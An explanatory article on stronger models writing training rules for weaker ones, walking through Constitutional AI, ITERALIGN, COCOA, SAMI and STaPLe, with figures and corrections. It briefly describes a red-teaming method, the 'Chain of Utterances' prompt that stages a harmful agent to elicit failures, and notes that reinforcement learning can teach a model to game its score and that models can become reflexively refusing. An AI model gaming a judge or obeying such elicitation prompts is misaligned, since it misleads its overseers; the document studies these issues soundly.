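# Using a stronger language model to write the rules a weaker model is trained to follow

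## What it means for one model to write another model's rules

Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, first learn from large amounts of text. Developers then shape how the models behave, sometimes by writing down how a model should answer and training it to answer that way. At first people wrote these instructions, but more recently researchers have used a second, more capable model to write them. The stronger model reviews the weaker model's answers, identifies problems in them, and writes rules, checklists or comments. Developers then use that text to train or prompt the weaker model.

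Suppose a small model answers questions about personal finance. A user asks for the monthly payment on a $200,000 loan over 25 years but doesn't give an interest rate. The model assumes 5 per cent and replies $1,169. If the lender charges 7 per cent, the payment is $1,414, and the user could not tell from the answer that the rate was a guess. The developer collects a few dozen such answers and asks a stronger model for rules that would have prevented the mistakes. The stronger model writes: "Do not guess a missing interest rate; ask for it." The small model rewrites its answers with that rule in its prompt, and the developer trains it on the rewritten versions. Another model then checks on new questions whether the small model asks for a missing rate.

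The stronger model here is the proposer because it writes the rules. The small model is the target model, and the model that checks the answers is the judge. A developer can assign these roles to separate models or give several to one model. *ITERALIGN* (Chen, Wen and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4 as the proposer, GPT-3.5-turbo as the judge and small open models as targets. A single model can also propose rules for itself, follow them and grade the result. But a model that is both proposer and judge can miss the same error in both roles. If it treats 5 per cent as a reasonable default, it will write no rule against the guess and will find nothing wrong with it when grading.

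### Principles, rubrics and critiques

A proposer can write rules that apply to many prompts, to one prompt, or to one answer. A principle applies to many prompts. For example, "When a calculation depends on a figure the user has not given, ask for it" applies to questions about loans, medicine doses and fuel costs. A set of principles used together is a constitution.

A rubric is a checklist for one prompt or one kind of prompt, often with weights. For the loan question it might give 5 points for asking for the interest rate, 3 for not stating a payment as though it were certain, and 1 for mentioning that fees can change the total. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, write the resulting score as a weighted sum:

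r(x, y) = Σₖ wₖ · s(cₖ, x, y)

In this formula, x is the prompt, y is the answer, cₖ is the k-th criterion, wₖ is its weight, and s is the judge's score on that criterion. If the judge gives 1 for a criterion met and 0 for one missed, an answer that asks for the rate and mentions fees but still states a payment of $1,169 gets 5 + 0 + 1 = 6 points out of 9.

A critique addresses one answer, such as "You assumed a rate of 5 per cent that the user never mentioned. Take out the $1,169 and ask what rate the lender has offered." It is no use for grading other answers, but it is the only one of these texts that includes instructions for fixing the answer it addresses.

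The boundaries between these terms are less sharp than the definitions suggest. Shan and Shao treat a constitution and a rubric as the same kind of object at different stages. A constitution states what is generally expected to matter before the prompt arrives, and a rubric narrows that expectation to the specific case. For example, the principle about missing figures becomes the criterion about the interest rate when applied to the loan question. They also point out that yes-or-no checklists are easy to add up but coarse, while free-text critiques are expressive but hard to turn into a number. This makes critiques better suited to rewriting and rubrics to scoring.

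### How a written rule changes a model

The quickest way to apply a rule is to put it in the target model's prompt, but the rule works only while it is there, so making the change last requires training.

In supervised fine-tuning, the developer gives the model prompts together with finished answers and adjusts it to reproduce those answers. A language model produces text one token at a time (a token is a word or part of a word) and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Fine-tuning minimises the loss

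L(θ) = −Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | all earlier tokens; θ)

where θ stands for the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, and yᵢ is the i-th token of the given answer. The loss falls as the model gives those tokens higher probability. The finished answers can be the target model's own, rewritten under the proposer's rules. The rule itself can stay out of the training text: after enough questions with missing figures, each followed by a request for the figure, the model acquires the habit without the sentence.

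Preference training needs only pairs of answers and a judgment of which answer in each pair is better. Developers can use many such judgments to train a preference model. *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (Kundu, Bai and colleagues, 2023) describes this as a language model that scores each answer separately and is trained to score the better one higher. Direct preference optimization, a later method, skips the preference model and trains the target model directly on the pairs. Human raters originally made the judgments. When a model makes them, developers call it AI feedback.

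In reinforcement learning, the target model writes answers, a preference model or a judge with a rubric scores them, and training makes the high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. With enough of this training, the model learns to score higher without giving better answers. Developers therefore usually maximise the average score minus a penalty, β · KL(new model ‖ starting model), where KL measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved from the starting model's and β sets the strength of the penalty.

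### Constitutional AI

All three kinds of training appear in the method this practice descends from. In *Constitutional AI*, a paper from the AI company Anthropic, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) set out to train an assistant to decline harmful requests and explain why, without using any human labels that marked answers as harmful. People wrote the principles, 16 for each of two stages, and models did nearly all the other work that concerned harm.

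The researchers started with a model they had trained, using human feedback, only to be helpful. When asked for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, it recommended a made-up app called VeryEasyHack. The researchers then added a prewritten request to identify anything harmful, unethical or illegal in the reply, and the model wrote that hacking into someone's wifi invades their privacy and may be illegal. They next asked it to rewrite the reply, and the new version advised against the hack and mentioned the legal trouble it could bring. The researchers ran four rounds of critique and revision on each of 182,831 prompts designed to draw out bad behaviour, picking a principle at random each time. They then fine-tuned a pretrained model on the original prompts paired with the revised answers, without the critiques, and mixed in ordinary helpful answers to keep it useful.

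In the next stage, the fine-tuned model wrote two answers to each harmful prompt. A separate "feedback model" judged each pair by one principle, for example to prefer what a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would more likely say. The probabilities it assigned to the two answers, for example 0.8 and 0.2, became the label. The researchers trained a preference model on these comparisons and 135,296 human comparisons on helpfulness, then used its scores for reinforcement learning.

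Crowdworkers who talked with the finished models, the largest of which had 52 billion parameters, rated them less harmful than models trained on human labels for harm. Bai and colleagues found that the critiques written during training often made inaccurate or overstated complaints, although the revisions were generally less harmful than the originals. For large models, skipping the critique made no noticeable difference to the harmlessness score. Adding more principles did not raise the score either. The procedure as a whole clearly worked, but it is hard to attribute its success to the wording of any particular rule.

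### When a model writes the principles too

In that project, Bai and colleagues read their model's failures and wrote rules against them, which later became a proposer's whole job. When they trained the model for too long, its replies to harmful prompts became harsh or included stock reassurance, telling users they were "valid, valued, and cared for". The researchers rewrote some principles to discourage accusatory and overwrought replies, which seemed to help.

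In Constitutional AI, a model interprets principles that people chose. Having a stronger model write the principles saves people effort, but it also lets the model decide which faults need a principle. People then influence the principles only through the examples and instructions the model receives and any review of what it writes.

Kundu and colleagues had already tested an intermediate case, in which humans wrote the constitution but reduced it to roughly one idea, to do what is best for humanity, and left the feedback model to work out what followed. Crowdworkers found the resulting assistant, with 175 billion parameters, almost as harmless as one trained under principles aimed at specific harms. The researchers worried that so short a constitution "offloads important normative questions to an opaque AI model". A proposer also answers such questions, but it writes its answers in sentences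 that a person can read, dispute and delete, while the feedback model's interpretation of "best for humanity" is never written down. There is also no written record of the faults that the proposer noticed but did not address.

### Why do it, and what is the alternative?

Some of the case for model-written rules comes from the same experiment. Kundu and colleagues found that detailed constitutions still gave finer control over particular harms, so specific rules are worth writing. For their tests, they wrote four principles for each of five traits, such as a stated desire for power. Writing twenty sentences is easy, but reading thousands of answers to learn which sentences a given model needs is slow. Someone has to repeat that work once training has changed the model's faults, because a list fixed in advance does not adapt to those changes.

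Human authors are also limited by what they know. Someone unfamiliar with lending may never think of the missing interest rate. Chen and colleagues make this argument against handwritten constitutions, and add that principles suited to one culture may be wrong in another. They also claim that rules drawn from a model's actual failures escape the biases of whoever proposes them. That seems too strong, because GPT-4 proposes the rules in their system, and it has biases too.

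The saving is easier to see when written rules are compared with ordinary human feedback. Bai and colleagues note that human feedback typically takes tens of thousands of labels, that nobody can summarise their combined effect, and that changing the objective requires collecting new ones. By contrast, anyone can read a page of rules and edit it in an afternoon.

A simpler way to use a stronger model is to copy it. The developer has it answer the loan questions and fine-tunes the small model on those answers, a form of distillation. Vicuna, one of the models that Chen and colleagues later used as a target, was made in much the same way. Its makers fine-tuned an open model on about 70,000 conversations from ShareGPT, a site where people posted their exchanges with ChatGPT. Copying needs no rules and no judge. But a developer cannot easily inspect what the examples teach or remove one part of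 it, and the small model may pick up the larger one's phrasing along with its good judgment. Readable rules are an advantage, but only a direct comparison can show whether a model trained on them is better than a copy.

### Who writes the rules at leading developers

Developers in several countries now publish documents describing how their models should behave, often called model specs. Kembery, Lambert and colleagues (2026), in *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs*, note that there is little independent guidance on writing them. Anthropic and OpenAI have each explained how they write theirs, and at both companies people remain in charge of the top-level text.

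Anthropic gives its models a part in writing the rules and a larger part in turning them into training data. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), published by Anthropic in January, names two people as lead authors and includes "several Claude models" among the others. Anthropic also asked earlier versions of Claude and outside experts for input. Claude uses the constitution to produce training conversations, answers that fit the document's values, and rankings of possible answers.

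Askell and colleagues generally prefer explained values to strict rules, and their reason applies to any proposer that writes narrow instructions. They grant that clear rules are predictable and make violations easy to spot. But they worry that a model trained always to recommend professional help on emotional topics, even when that doesn't serve the person, could learn that it is the kind of entity that cares more about covering itself than about the person's needs. They present this as their current understanding and report no experiment for it in the constitution. By the same logic, a model trained to ask for every missing figure might stop offering estimates to people who want one.

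OpenAI says its staff write its Model Spec. According to *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), dozens of people have contributed text, anyone at the company can propose changes, and a group drawn from across its departments approves the final version. In October 2026 the company reorganised the document around five values, including faithfulness to human intent, to help models use judgement in situations their instructions don't cover (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*).

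OpenAI has also argued against leaving all of this to a clever enough model. It accepts that intelligence can often replace detailed rules in subjects with objective answers, such as mathematics. But intelligence does not settle how to trade one value against another, and a model told only to be "helpful and safe" would end up making choices that people ought to be able to debate. The loan rule mostly has an objective answer, since anyone can check a payment with a calculator. One of OpenAI's own examples depends on a value judgment. A user wants a business plan for a tobacco company, and the Model Spec's approved answer supplies it without first asking the user to justify the venture. A proposer shown the same answer might well write a rule against it, which no calculation could prove wrong.

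## A complete run, from failures to rules to a retrained model

ITERALIGN, the system in which GPT-4 wrote rules for small open models, automates the whole process from finding failures to retraining. Chen and colleagues published it in 2024, and much stronger models have since replaced every model they used. It is still a good first example because the procedure is short and the paper includes the prompts, some of the rules and detailed scores.

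The target models came from three families, each with 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter versions. Llama-2 is a pretrained model from Meta that can continue text but has not been trained as an assistant. Llama-2-chat is the version Meta then trained as an assistant, using more than a million human annotations. Vicuna was fine-tuned on people's ChatGPT conversations and can answer like an assistant, but it has had no reinforcement learning from human ratings.

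### From a harmful prompt to a revised answer

The loop begins with red-teaming, or sending a model prompts designed to make it fail. Chen and colleagues took prompts from three existing collections and ran the loop separately on each. Anthropic's hh-rlhf contains 38,961 transcripts of people trying to get harmful replies out of an AI assistant. HarmfulQA has 1,960 harmful questions on ten topics. DangerousQA has 200 questions, which an older OpenAI model wrote when prompted with six adjectives such as "racist", "illegal" and "toxic". To make failures more likely, the researchers used a "Chain of Utterances" prompt, which shows the target model sample conversations between a harmful agent and another agent that helps it regardless of safety.

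GPT-3.5-turbo judged each answer. Its prompt describes it as a helpful, harmless and honest assistant that "evaluates the quality of the language in positive or negative", but doesn't define "positive" or "negative". An insult, a wrong sum and instructions for picking a lock could all count as negative, and the verdict alone would not show which fault led to it.

GPT-4, the proposer, received the negative answers and the prompts that had led to them. Its own prompt repeats the judge's and adds that, if the language is negative, it should propose "multiple very specific principles, rules or constitutions" to make the assistant more helpful, harmless and honest. Chen and colleagues wanted rules that covered what the failures had in common, but their published prompt includes neither an instruction to look for common faults nor a list of the rules GPT-4 has already written.

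The target model then received the rules in its prompt and revised its own answers. It compared each answer with the rules one at a time, in random order, and rewrote the answer when it judged a change necessary. The main difference from copying a stronger model is that the target wrote every answer it later learned from, although GPT-4 wrote the rules.

GPT-3.5-turbo judged the revised answers with the same prompt it had used on the originals, and passed all of them. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the target models' ability to learn from text in their prompts. The perfect pass rate is hard to trust, though, because Llama-2-7b picked the more harmless of two answers in only 36 of 58 test cases before training, yet every revision it wrote passed. A judge looking for "positive" language might accept an answer that merely sounds like the rules. The same judge had also flagged the original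 failures, so a fault it missed in an original answer could go unnoticed in the revision too and enter the training data.

The last step was supervised fine-tuning on the revised answers, using the standard loss given earlier. Chen and colleagues call these answers the ground truth, although the target model wrote them. The loss has no term for the rules or the judge's verdict, so training reinforces a revision that follows a rule badly as strongly as one that follows it well. The researchers updated all of the model's parameters, with a small learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁶.

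The retrained model then answered the next batch of red-team prompts, and the cycle repeated. If the judge flagged nothing in a batch, the loop skipped training, so most of the training came early. In the run that Chen and colleagues describe in most detail, Vicuna-7B with hh-rlhf, the judge found negative answers in only 81 batches. They don't say how many prompts a batch held. Their training batch size was 2, and if these batches were the same size, at most 162 revised answers produced the whole change in the model.

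They take the lack of later failures as a sign that the model was well aligned by then. That may be true, at least on prompts like these, but the judge would also stop flagging failures if the model had learned to write in a tone the judge rated well, and the loop provides no way to distinguish the two.

### The rules GPT-4 wrote

At iteration 0, GPT-4 wrote five rules for Vicuna-7B. One was that the assistant "should prioritize the well-being and safety of all living beings". Others were to promote peaceful and respectful interactions and not to encourage violence. GPT-4 had been prompted for very specific principles, but these were general enough to write without reading any of Vicuna's answers. One badly worded rule was that the assistant "should not evaluate or support any harmful, unethical, or illegal actions", which, read literally, would stop the model from explaining why a harmful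 action is harmful.

By iteration 78, GPT-4 had moved on to rules about arithmetic. It wrote "Ensure accuracy in mathematical calculations" and "Double-check calculations to avoid errors", and added a rule about giving correct answers with explanations. Not all red-team prompts are attacks, which may explain how they led to such rules. *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues, 2024) examined a closely related set of Anthropic's conversations and found harmless questions among the crowdworkers' attempts, including one about whether time flows only forward. If someone asked Vicuna for a sum and it answered incorrectly, the judge could reasonably have labelled the answer negative.

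So the loop could find a fault nobody was looking for. The rules GPT-4 wrote are less impressive. They state the desired result but give no method for reaching it, and prompting a small model to be accurate doesn't make it good at arithmetic. The rules also wouldn't have helped with the loan question, because the payment of $1,169 is correct for a rate of 5 per cent and double-checking the calculation would have confirmed it.

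Chen and colleagues describe a progression from general rules to specialised ones as training removes the common faults. The arithmetic rules fit that account, but the output from iteration 61 doesn't. In it, GPT-4 wrote that Vicuna-7B should never support illegal activities, harm to others or unethical behaviour and should put everyone's safety first, which is nearly what GPT-4 had written at iteration 0. The earlier training may not have fixed the problem, or GPT-4 may have used a stock rule for a new failure. Its prompt included no list of earlier rules, so nothing in the prompt discouraged it from repeating one.

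The rules for Vicuna-13B were stranger. At iteration 0, they were to avoid "repetitive and redundant thoughts", favouring an agenda, and hidden motives. GPT-4 was probably reacting more to the staged conversation between scheming agents in the red-team prompt than to anything Vicuna would do for an ordinary user.

At iteration 37, GPT-4 mostly commented on a single message instead of writing a general rule. Its output begins "The message is neutral as it is an internal thought" and adds that the message contains nothing harmful or unethical. It ends by advising that the assistant should give unbiased information and not favour an agenda. The proposer's assessment also conflicted with the judge's, since GPT-3.5-turbo had flagged text that GPT-4 called neutral. Chen and colleagues describe no step for resolving such conflicts or rejecting unusable output, and they print the comment as one of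 the constitutions their system produced.

### Results on the benchmarks

The researchers tested each target before and after the loop on BIG-bench HHH Eval, a multiple-choice benchmark. HHH stands for helpful, honest and harmless. Each question comes with two prepared answers, and the model has to prefer the better one. The benchmark has 221 questions, with 58 on harmlessness, 59 on helpfulness, 61 on honesty and 43 on other matters, according to *AI as Decision-Maker* (2024), which used them to fine-tune a different model.

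Chen and colleagues report the scores as fractions. Multiplying each category's score by its number of questions gives whole numbers of correct answers, which are easier to compare:

| Target model | Before | After hh-rlhf | After HarmfulQA | After DangerousQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b | 149 | 163 | 153 | 154 |
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 173 | 179 | 181 | 179 |
| Vicuna-7b | 166 | 180 | 172 | 172 |
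| Llama-2-13b | 164 | 172 | 166 | 164 |
| Llama-2-13b-chat | 184 | 184 | 185 | 184 |
| Vicuna-13b | 167 | 169 | 168 | 167 |

All three 7B models improved by 4 to 14 questions with every collection. At 13B, Llama-2 gained 8 questions with hh-rlhf, but no other 13B run gained more than 2, and DangerousQA changed none of the three totals. For comparison, *Principle-Driven Self-Alignment of Language Models from Scratch with Minimal Human Supervision* (Sun, Shen and colleagues, 2023) reports a ChatGPT score of 0.87 on this benchmark, or about 192 questions.

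Harmlessness improved most. With hh-rlhf, Llama-2-7b went from 36 to 45 correct answers out of 58, a gain of 15.5 percentage points, and Vicuna-7b went from 46 to 54, a gain of 13.8 points. (Chen and colleagues claim in their abstract that harmlessness improved by up to 13.5 per cent, which matches no row of their table.) They point out that hh-rlhf resembles the benchmark's questions more closely than the other collections do, so some of the improvement may come from training on similar material.

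Other abilities sometimes got worse. Llama-2-13b with HarmfulQA gained 7 questions on harmlessness but lost 3 on helpfulness and 5 on honesty, and its total rose only because it also gained 3 in the "other" category. The effect was milder in the Vicuna-7B run, where harmlessness rose steadily while helpfulness and honesty went up and down. Chen and colleagues' explanation is that most of the failures in hh-rlhf are harmful answers that are otherwise helpful and honest, so revising them mainly teaches harmlessness.

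They also used TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that tempt a model to repeat common falsehoods. In its multiple-choice version the model rates each option as true or false, and scores a point if it ranks the right option first. The table gives the percentage correct:

| Target model | Before | After hh-rlhf | After HarmfulQA | After DangerousQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b | 37.3 | 52.9 | 41.7 | 43.5 |
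| Llama-2-7b-chat | 61.8 | 61.2 | 59.7 | 62.8 |
| Vicuna-7b | 53.5 | 59.1 | 60.7 | 55.1 |
| Llama-2-13b | 45.5 | 47.0 | 45.5 | 45.5 |
| Llama-2-13b-chat | 62.8 | 63.9 | 65.6 | 62.3 |
| Vicuna-13b | 67.6 | 67.8 | 67.7 | 67.4 |

The 15-point rise for Llama-2-7b stands out. Chen and colleagues suggest that smaller models improve more because red-teaming exposes more of their faults. But Llama-2-7b had not been trained as an assistant, so it might have improved from practice at answering questions, whatever the rules said. Chen and colleagues did not run the loop without rules, which could have separated these two explanations.

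The other results were mixed. Llama-2-7b-chat got worse with two of the three collections, by as much as 2.1 points. Of the nine runs at 13B, five improved the score, two left it unchanged and two lowered it. The largest gain was 2.8 points. Llama-2-13b with DangerousQA scored the same on both benchmarks as before, which suggests that the loop found little or nothing to train on.

Chen and colleagues call the improvement significant at both sizes, but they ran each combination once and did no significance tests. They say that fully fine-tuning such models several times costs too much, and acknowledge that a test would have strengthened the paper. Repeated runs would have been especially useful here because the models sampled their answers at random and the order of the rules was also random. A second run would have flagged different answers, and GPT-4 would have written different rules for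 them.

The HHH benchmark has 221 questions, so a score near 0.74 has a standard error of about 0.03, or six to seven questions. Testing the same model before and after training on the same questions usually reduces the error somewhat, but a change of one or two questions is still no evidence of improvement. Nearly all the HHH gains for Llama-2-13b-chat and Vicuna-13b are that small. The gains of 14 questions for Llama-2-7b and Vicuna-7b are much harder to attribute to the choice of questions, though a second run might have produced a different figure.

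### Human ratings

Multiple-choice tests don't measure how well a model writes, so the researchers also had three annotators judge each of the 13B models' written answers to TruthfulQA questions. The share of satisfactory answers rose from 7.5 to 10 per cent for Llama-2, from 28.3 to 55.8 per cent for Llama-2-chat, and from 29.2 to 44.2 per cent for Vicuna. The annotators agreed closely, with an average Cohen's kappa of 0.88 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect).

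These are the best results for the larger models, but the evaluation was probably small. Chen and colleagues don't say how many answers the annotators read, but all six percentages are multiples of 1/120, which would fit 40 answers with three ratings each. They also don't say which red-team collection they used to train these models, or whether the annotators knew which answers came from the trained versions.

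They describe the human ratings as highly correlated with the benchmark results, but the correlation is hard to see in the figures for these models. Llama-2-13b-chat nearly doubled its share of satisfactory answers, yet its HHH score changed by at most one question. Llama-2-13b had the largest HHH gain of the three but the smallest improvement in the human ratings.

One possible reason is that choosing between two prepared answers is a different task from writing a good one. Sun and colleagues found a similar gap when they trained a 65-billion-parameter model to follow written principles. A final round of training made the model's written answers longer and better, but lowered its HHH score from 0.85 to 0.83. If the same applies here, the multiple-choice tables may understate how much the loop improved Llama-2-13b-chat. But the only evidence for a large improvement would then be a few dozen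 answers from a single run.

### The comparison with human-feedback training

Chen and colleagues report that ITERALIGN raised Llama-2-7b's score on the HHH benchmark from 0.6742 to 0.8140 with HarmfulQA, and Vicuna-7b's from 0.7511 to 0.8145 with hh-rlhf. Llama-2-7b-chat, the version Meta trained with human feedback, scores 0.7828. If the reported scores are right, a loop that used fewer than 2,000 questions and no human ratings improved Llama-2-7b's score more than Meta's training did with over a million human annotations.

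The 0.8140 cannot be right. The same row of the table gives Llama-2-7b 0.6552 for harmlessness, 0.6949 for helpfulness, 0.6393 for honesty and 0.8140 for the other questions. An average of these four scores must be lower than the highest of them, however many questions each category has. Using the actual numbers of questions, the correct answers are:

- harmlessness: 0.6552 × 58 = 38
- helpfulness: 0.6949 × 59 = 41
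- honesty: 0.6393 × 61 = 39
- other: 0.8140 × 43 = 35

The total is 153 out of 221, or 0.692.

The same calculation reproduces the other 23 overall scores in the table to four decimal places, so the numbers of questions are not the problem. For Llama-2-7b, for example, it gives 149/221 = 0.6742 before training and 163/221 = 0.7376 after hh-rlhf. No whole number of correct answers out of 221 gives 0.8140, since 179 gives 0.8100 and 180 gives 0.8145. The "other" score in the neighbouring column is 35/43 = 0.8140, so most likely someone copied it into the "overall" column by mistake.

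With the corrected figure, Llama-2-7b does best with hh-rlhf, where it gained 14 questions. Meta's human-feedback training gained 24 from the same starting point. ITERALIGN therefore did not beat Meta's training, but it achieved more than half the gain with far less data. The correction also contradicts Chen and colleagues' claim that Llama-2 does best with HarmfulQA, since at both sizes it does better with hh-rlhf.

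The arithmetic behind the Vicuna figure is correct. Vicuna-7b finished with 180 correct answers, against 173 for Llama-2-7b-chat. But it had started at 166, because its makers had already trained it on ChatGPT's answers, and the loop again added 14. Its final score reflects both that earlier training and ITERALIGN, so it can't show that ITERALIGN alone does more than human feedback.

The comparison favours the loop in two other ways. For each target, the researchers report the best of three runs, chosen by its score on the same benchmark. They also compare Meta's million annotations with the 38,961 transcripts in hh-rlhf as though only the annotations had needed much human work. Crowdworkers produced those transcripts by trying to make a model misbehave in conversation. The loop removed the need for people to rate answers, but its most successful runs still depended on the crowdworkers' attacks.

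The results for Llama-2-7b-chat may be more useful to a developer than the comparison with Meta. That model had already been trained on human feedback, and ITERALIGN still helped it answer 6 to 8 more HHH questions correctly, depending on the collection. On TruthfulQA, however, two of the same runs lowered its score and one raised it.

### A later version of the loop

*Governance in Motion* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called COCOA that follows the same sequence and fixes some of these weaknesses. The judge rates helpfulness and harmlessness separately, so each failure comes with some indication of its type. The proposer receives the existing categories of rules and assigns each failure to one of them or to a new one. Its prompt for harmlessness rules also includes the instruction to "avoid suggesting broad or automatic refusals". The system adds new rules to a lasting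 constitution, and when the constitution grows too long, it groups similar rules and keeps one from each group. The final version has 30 rules.

In one example, a user asks for advice on cheating on a spouse. The target model refused without explanation, which the judge counted as unhelpful. The proposer then wrote rules for both harmlessness and helpfulness, and the model following them still declined, but gave its reasons and suggested counselling. Some of the final rules are much more specific to particular failures than any that ITERALIGN produced at iteration 0. For example, under one rule the model should direct people who have to deal with a dead body to legal and professional authorities.

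The judge is still checking its own repairs, and the problem is in one way worse here, because GPT-4o-mini flags the failures, writes the rules and approves the revisions, whereas ITERALIGN divided the work between two models. Huang and colleagues did measure fine-tuning separately from the reinforcement learning that followed. Their target, Qwen2-7B-Instruct, was already a trained assistant, and fine-tuning on its revised answers raised its HHH score from 84.16 to 85.07 per cent, or from 186 correct answers to 188. The gain was larger on SafeRLHF, where the model has to pick the safer of two answers, with the score rising from 77.76 to 83.04 per cent.

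## Choosing the proposer and deciding how strong it must be

ITERALIGN always used GPT-4 to write the rules, and all its targets were much weaker, so its results don't show whether a less capable proposer would have done as well. This matters most to developers training a leading model, who may have no stronger model to use. Researchers have tried proposers both weaker and stronger than the target, and have also had targets write their own rules.

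A "stronger" model may be one that is larger, solves more problems, or is better at explaining another model's mistakes. The same model doesn't always rank first on all three.

### A weaker proposer

SAMI, a method from Stanford University, starts with a pretrained model and trains it to follow the rules in its prompt more closely. It needs no human ratings or example answers. *Self-Supervised Alignment with Mutual Information Learning to Follow Principles without Preference Labels* (Fränken, Zelikman and colleagues, 2024) uses SAMI to test whether a weak model can write rules for a stronger one.

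The proposer writes each rule together with its opposite. For summaries of Reddit posts, the researchers asked Mistral-7b-instruct, a small assistant model, for rules about being concise and comprehensive. It wrote "Summaries should be brief and to the point, avoiding unnecessary details" and, as the opposite, that summaries should be lengthy and include unnecessary details. Combining the good or bad version of one rule with the good or bad version of the other gives four constitutions. The target model summarises each post under two of them, and training strengthens the link between each summary and the constitution it was written under.

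The quantity SAMI tries to raise is the conditional mutual information I(Y; C | X), which measures how much the constitution C tells you about the answer Y once you know the prompt X. It can't be calculated directly for a language model, so the researchers maximise a lower bound on it. For one prompt x, with n constitutions c₁ to cₙ and the answer yⱼ that the model wrote under each cⱼ, the objective is the average value of

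(1/2n) Σⱼ [ log( π(yⱼ | x, cⱼ) / (1/n) Σₖ π(yₖ | x, cⱼ) ) + log( π(yⱼ | x, cⱼ) / (1/n) Σₖ π(yⱼ | x, cₖ) ) ]

where π is the probability the target model gives to an answer. The first logarithm compares different answers under the same constitution. The second compares the same answer under different constitutions.

For the loan question, suppose one constitution tells the model to ask for a missing rate and another tells it to assume one. The answer "What rate has the lender offered?" might have probability 0.03 under the first and 0.01 under the second. (Real answers have far smaller probabilities, but only the ratio matters.) The average is 0.02, so the second logarithm is log(0.03/0.02), or about 0.41. It would be 0 if the constitution made no difference, and with two constitutions it can't exceed log 2, about 0.69.

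This formula rewards the model as much for guessing when the constitution tells it to guess as for asking when the constitution tells it to ask. SAMI therefore teaches the model to follow rules and leaves the developer to put the right ones in the prompt afterwards. The final model was only six gradient steps away from the pretrained one, partly because longer training can make the model produce gibberish.

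Fränken and colleagues compared two proposers, mistral-7b-instruct and Claude Opus, which was Anthropic's most capable model at the time. The targets were mistral-7b and the larger mixtral-8x7b. GPT-4 read pairs of summaries of 250 posts and chose the one that better followed both rules. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that the trained target won:

| Proposer | Target model | Against its own pretrained version | Against mistral-7b-instruct |
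|---|---|---|---|
| mistral-7b-instruct | mistral-7b | 71 | 47 |
| mistral-7b-instruct | mixtral-8x7b | 63 | 65 |
| Claude Opus | mistral-7b | 70 | 44 |
| Claude Opus | mixtral-8x7b | 62 | 68 |

People usually cite the 65 per cent result, which means that mixtral-8x7b, trained on a weaker model's rules, wrote better summaries than that weaker model. But mixtral-8x7b was already slightly ahead before this training, so the 63 per cent result against its own pretrained version is a better measure of what the training did.

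Switching the proposer from mistral-7b-instruct to Claude Opus changed the results by between 1 and 3 points. With 250 posts, each figure has a standard error of about 3 points, so there's no sign that the stronger proposer helped. But there was little room for it to help, because people had already chosen the two principles and neither proposer saw any of the target's summaries. The proposer only had to define "concise" and "comprehensive". Claude Opus used 36 words to define "concise", compared with 11 for mistral-7b-instruct. In another experiment, on dialogue, Claude's rules were so wordy that the researchers shortened them by hand.

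So a small model can word a rule once someone has decided what the rule should be about. This experiment didn't test whether the model could read a few dozen loan answers and notice the missing interest rate.

An experiment with preference labels has a similar limit. In *Your Weak LLM is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment*, Tao and Li (2024) trained a 125-million-parameter model on human comparisons, then had it choose the better answer in new pairs. A separate reward model rated models of up to 13 billion parameters trained on these choices about as highly as models trained on human choices, and sometimes higher. For a student with 1.3 billion parameters, the small model's labels worked better than labels from GPT-4, which had instructions but no training for the task. This is good evidence that training for a task can make up for size. But the small model learned its standards from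 people, and picking the better of two answers is easier than writing the rule that separates them.

### The target as its own proposer

In Self-Taught Principle Learning (STaPLe), the target model finds its own principles, using a reference answer as a hint about what it did wrong. Ramji, Naseem and Fernandez Astudillo tested the method at IBM Research on three assistant models with 7 or 8 billion parameters (*Latent Principle Discovery for Language Model Self-Improvement*, 2025).

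In the discovery step, the model answers a prompt and the system uses Rouge-L to measure how closely the answer resembles the reference. Rouge-L is based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, allowing gaps. If the score is at least 0.4, the system leaves the answer alone. Otherwise it shows the model its answer beside the reference and asks for a high-level principle that would bring the answer closer to the reference. The model proposes 16 principles, then criticises and rewrites its answer once for each. It can't see the reference while rewriting, which makes copying harder. The system keeps the rewrite closest to the reference if it is closer than the original answer, and otherwise discards the example.

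In the loan case, the model would be given its answer of $1,169 and a reference that asks for the rate. It might propose the rule "Clarify missing information", then rewrite its answer to ask what rate the lender is offering. The rewrite shares more words with the reference, so it would be kept.

In the learning step, the researchers fine-tuned the model on the sequence of prompt, first answer, principle and improved answer, leaving out the critique. The trained model then wrote an answer, named a principle and revised the answer without being told to. They repeated both steps four times, with 50,000 prompts in the first round and 10,000 new ones in each later round.

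The mathematics treats the principle as a hidden variable, something that explains the gap between two answers but doesn't appear in the data. If y¹ is the first answer, y² the revision, z the principle and y* the reference, the method tries to increase

p(y* | x, y¹) = Σ p(y* | x, y¹, z, y²) · p(y², z | x, y¹; θ)

where the sum runs over all possible principles and revisions. The second factor is the model's probability of producing that principle and revision. The first is a measure of how well the revision matches the reference, and STaPLe makes it proportional to the improvement in Rouge-L, or zero if there is none. Nobody can add up every possible principle, so the 16 samples stand in for the sum. Alternating between estimating the hidden variable and updating the model is a standard statistical technique called expectation-maximisation.

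Ramji and colleagues compared STaPLe with several simpler treatments. The table gives scores on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of 805 instructions on which a judge model compares each answer with another model's and corrects for length. The figures are percentages of wins, and the last three columns are from the fourth round:

| Model | Start | Prompted to revise | Trained on references | Trained on revisions without principles | STaPLe | STaPLe with clustering |
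|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 26.9 | 26.1 | 26.4 | 31.8 | 33.4 | 34.9 |
| Granite-3.1-8B | 30.2 | 31.7 | 30.1 | 35.6 | 38.4 | 38.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 30.4 | 30.7 | 30.0 | 37.8 | 40.2 | 39.9 |

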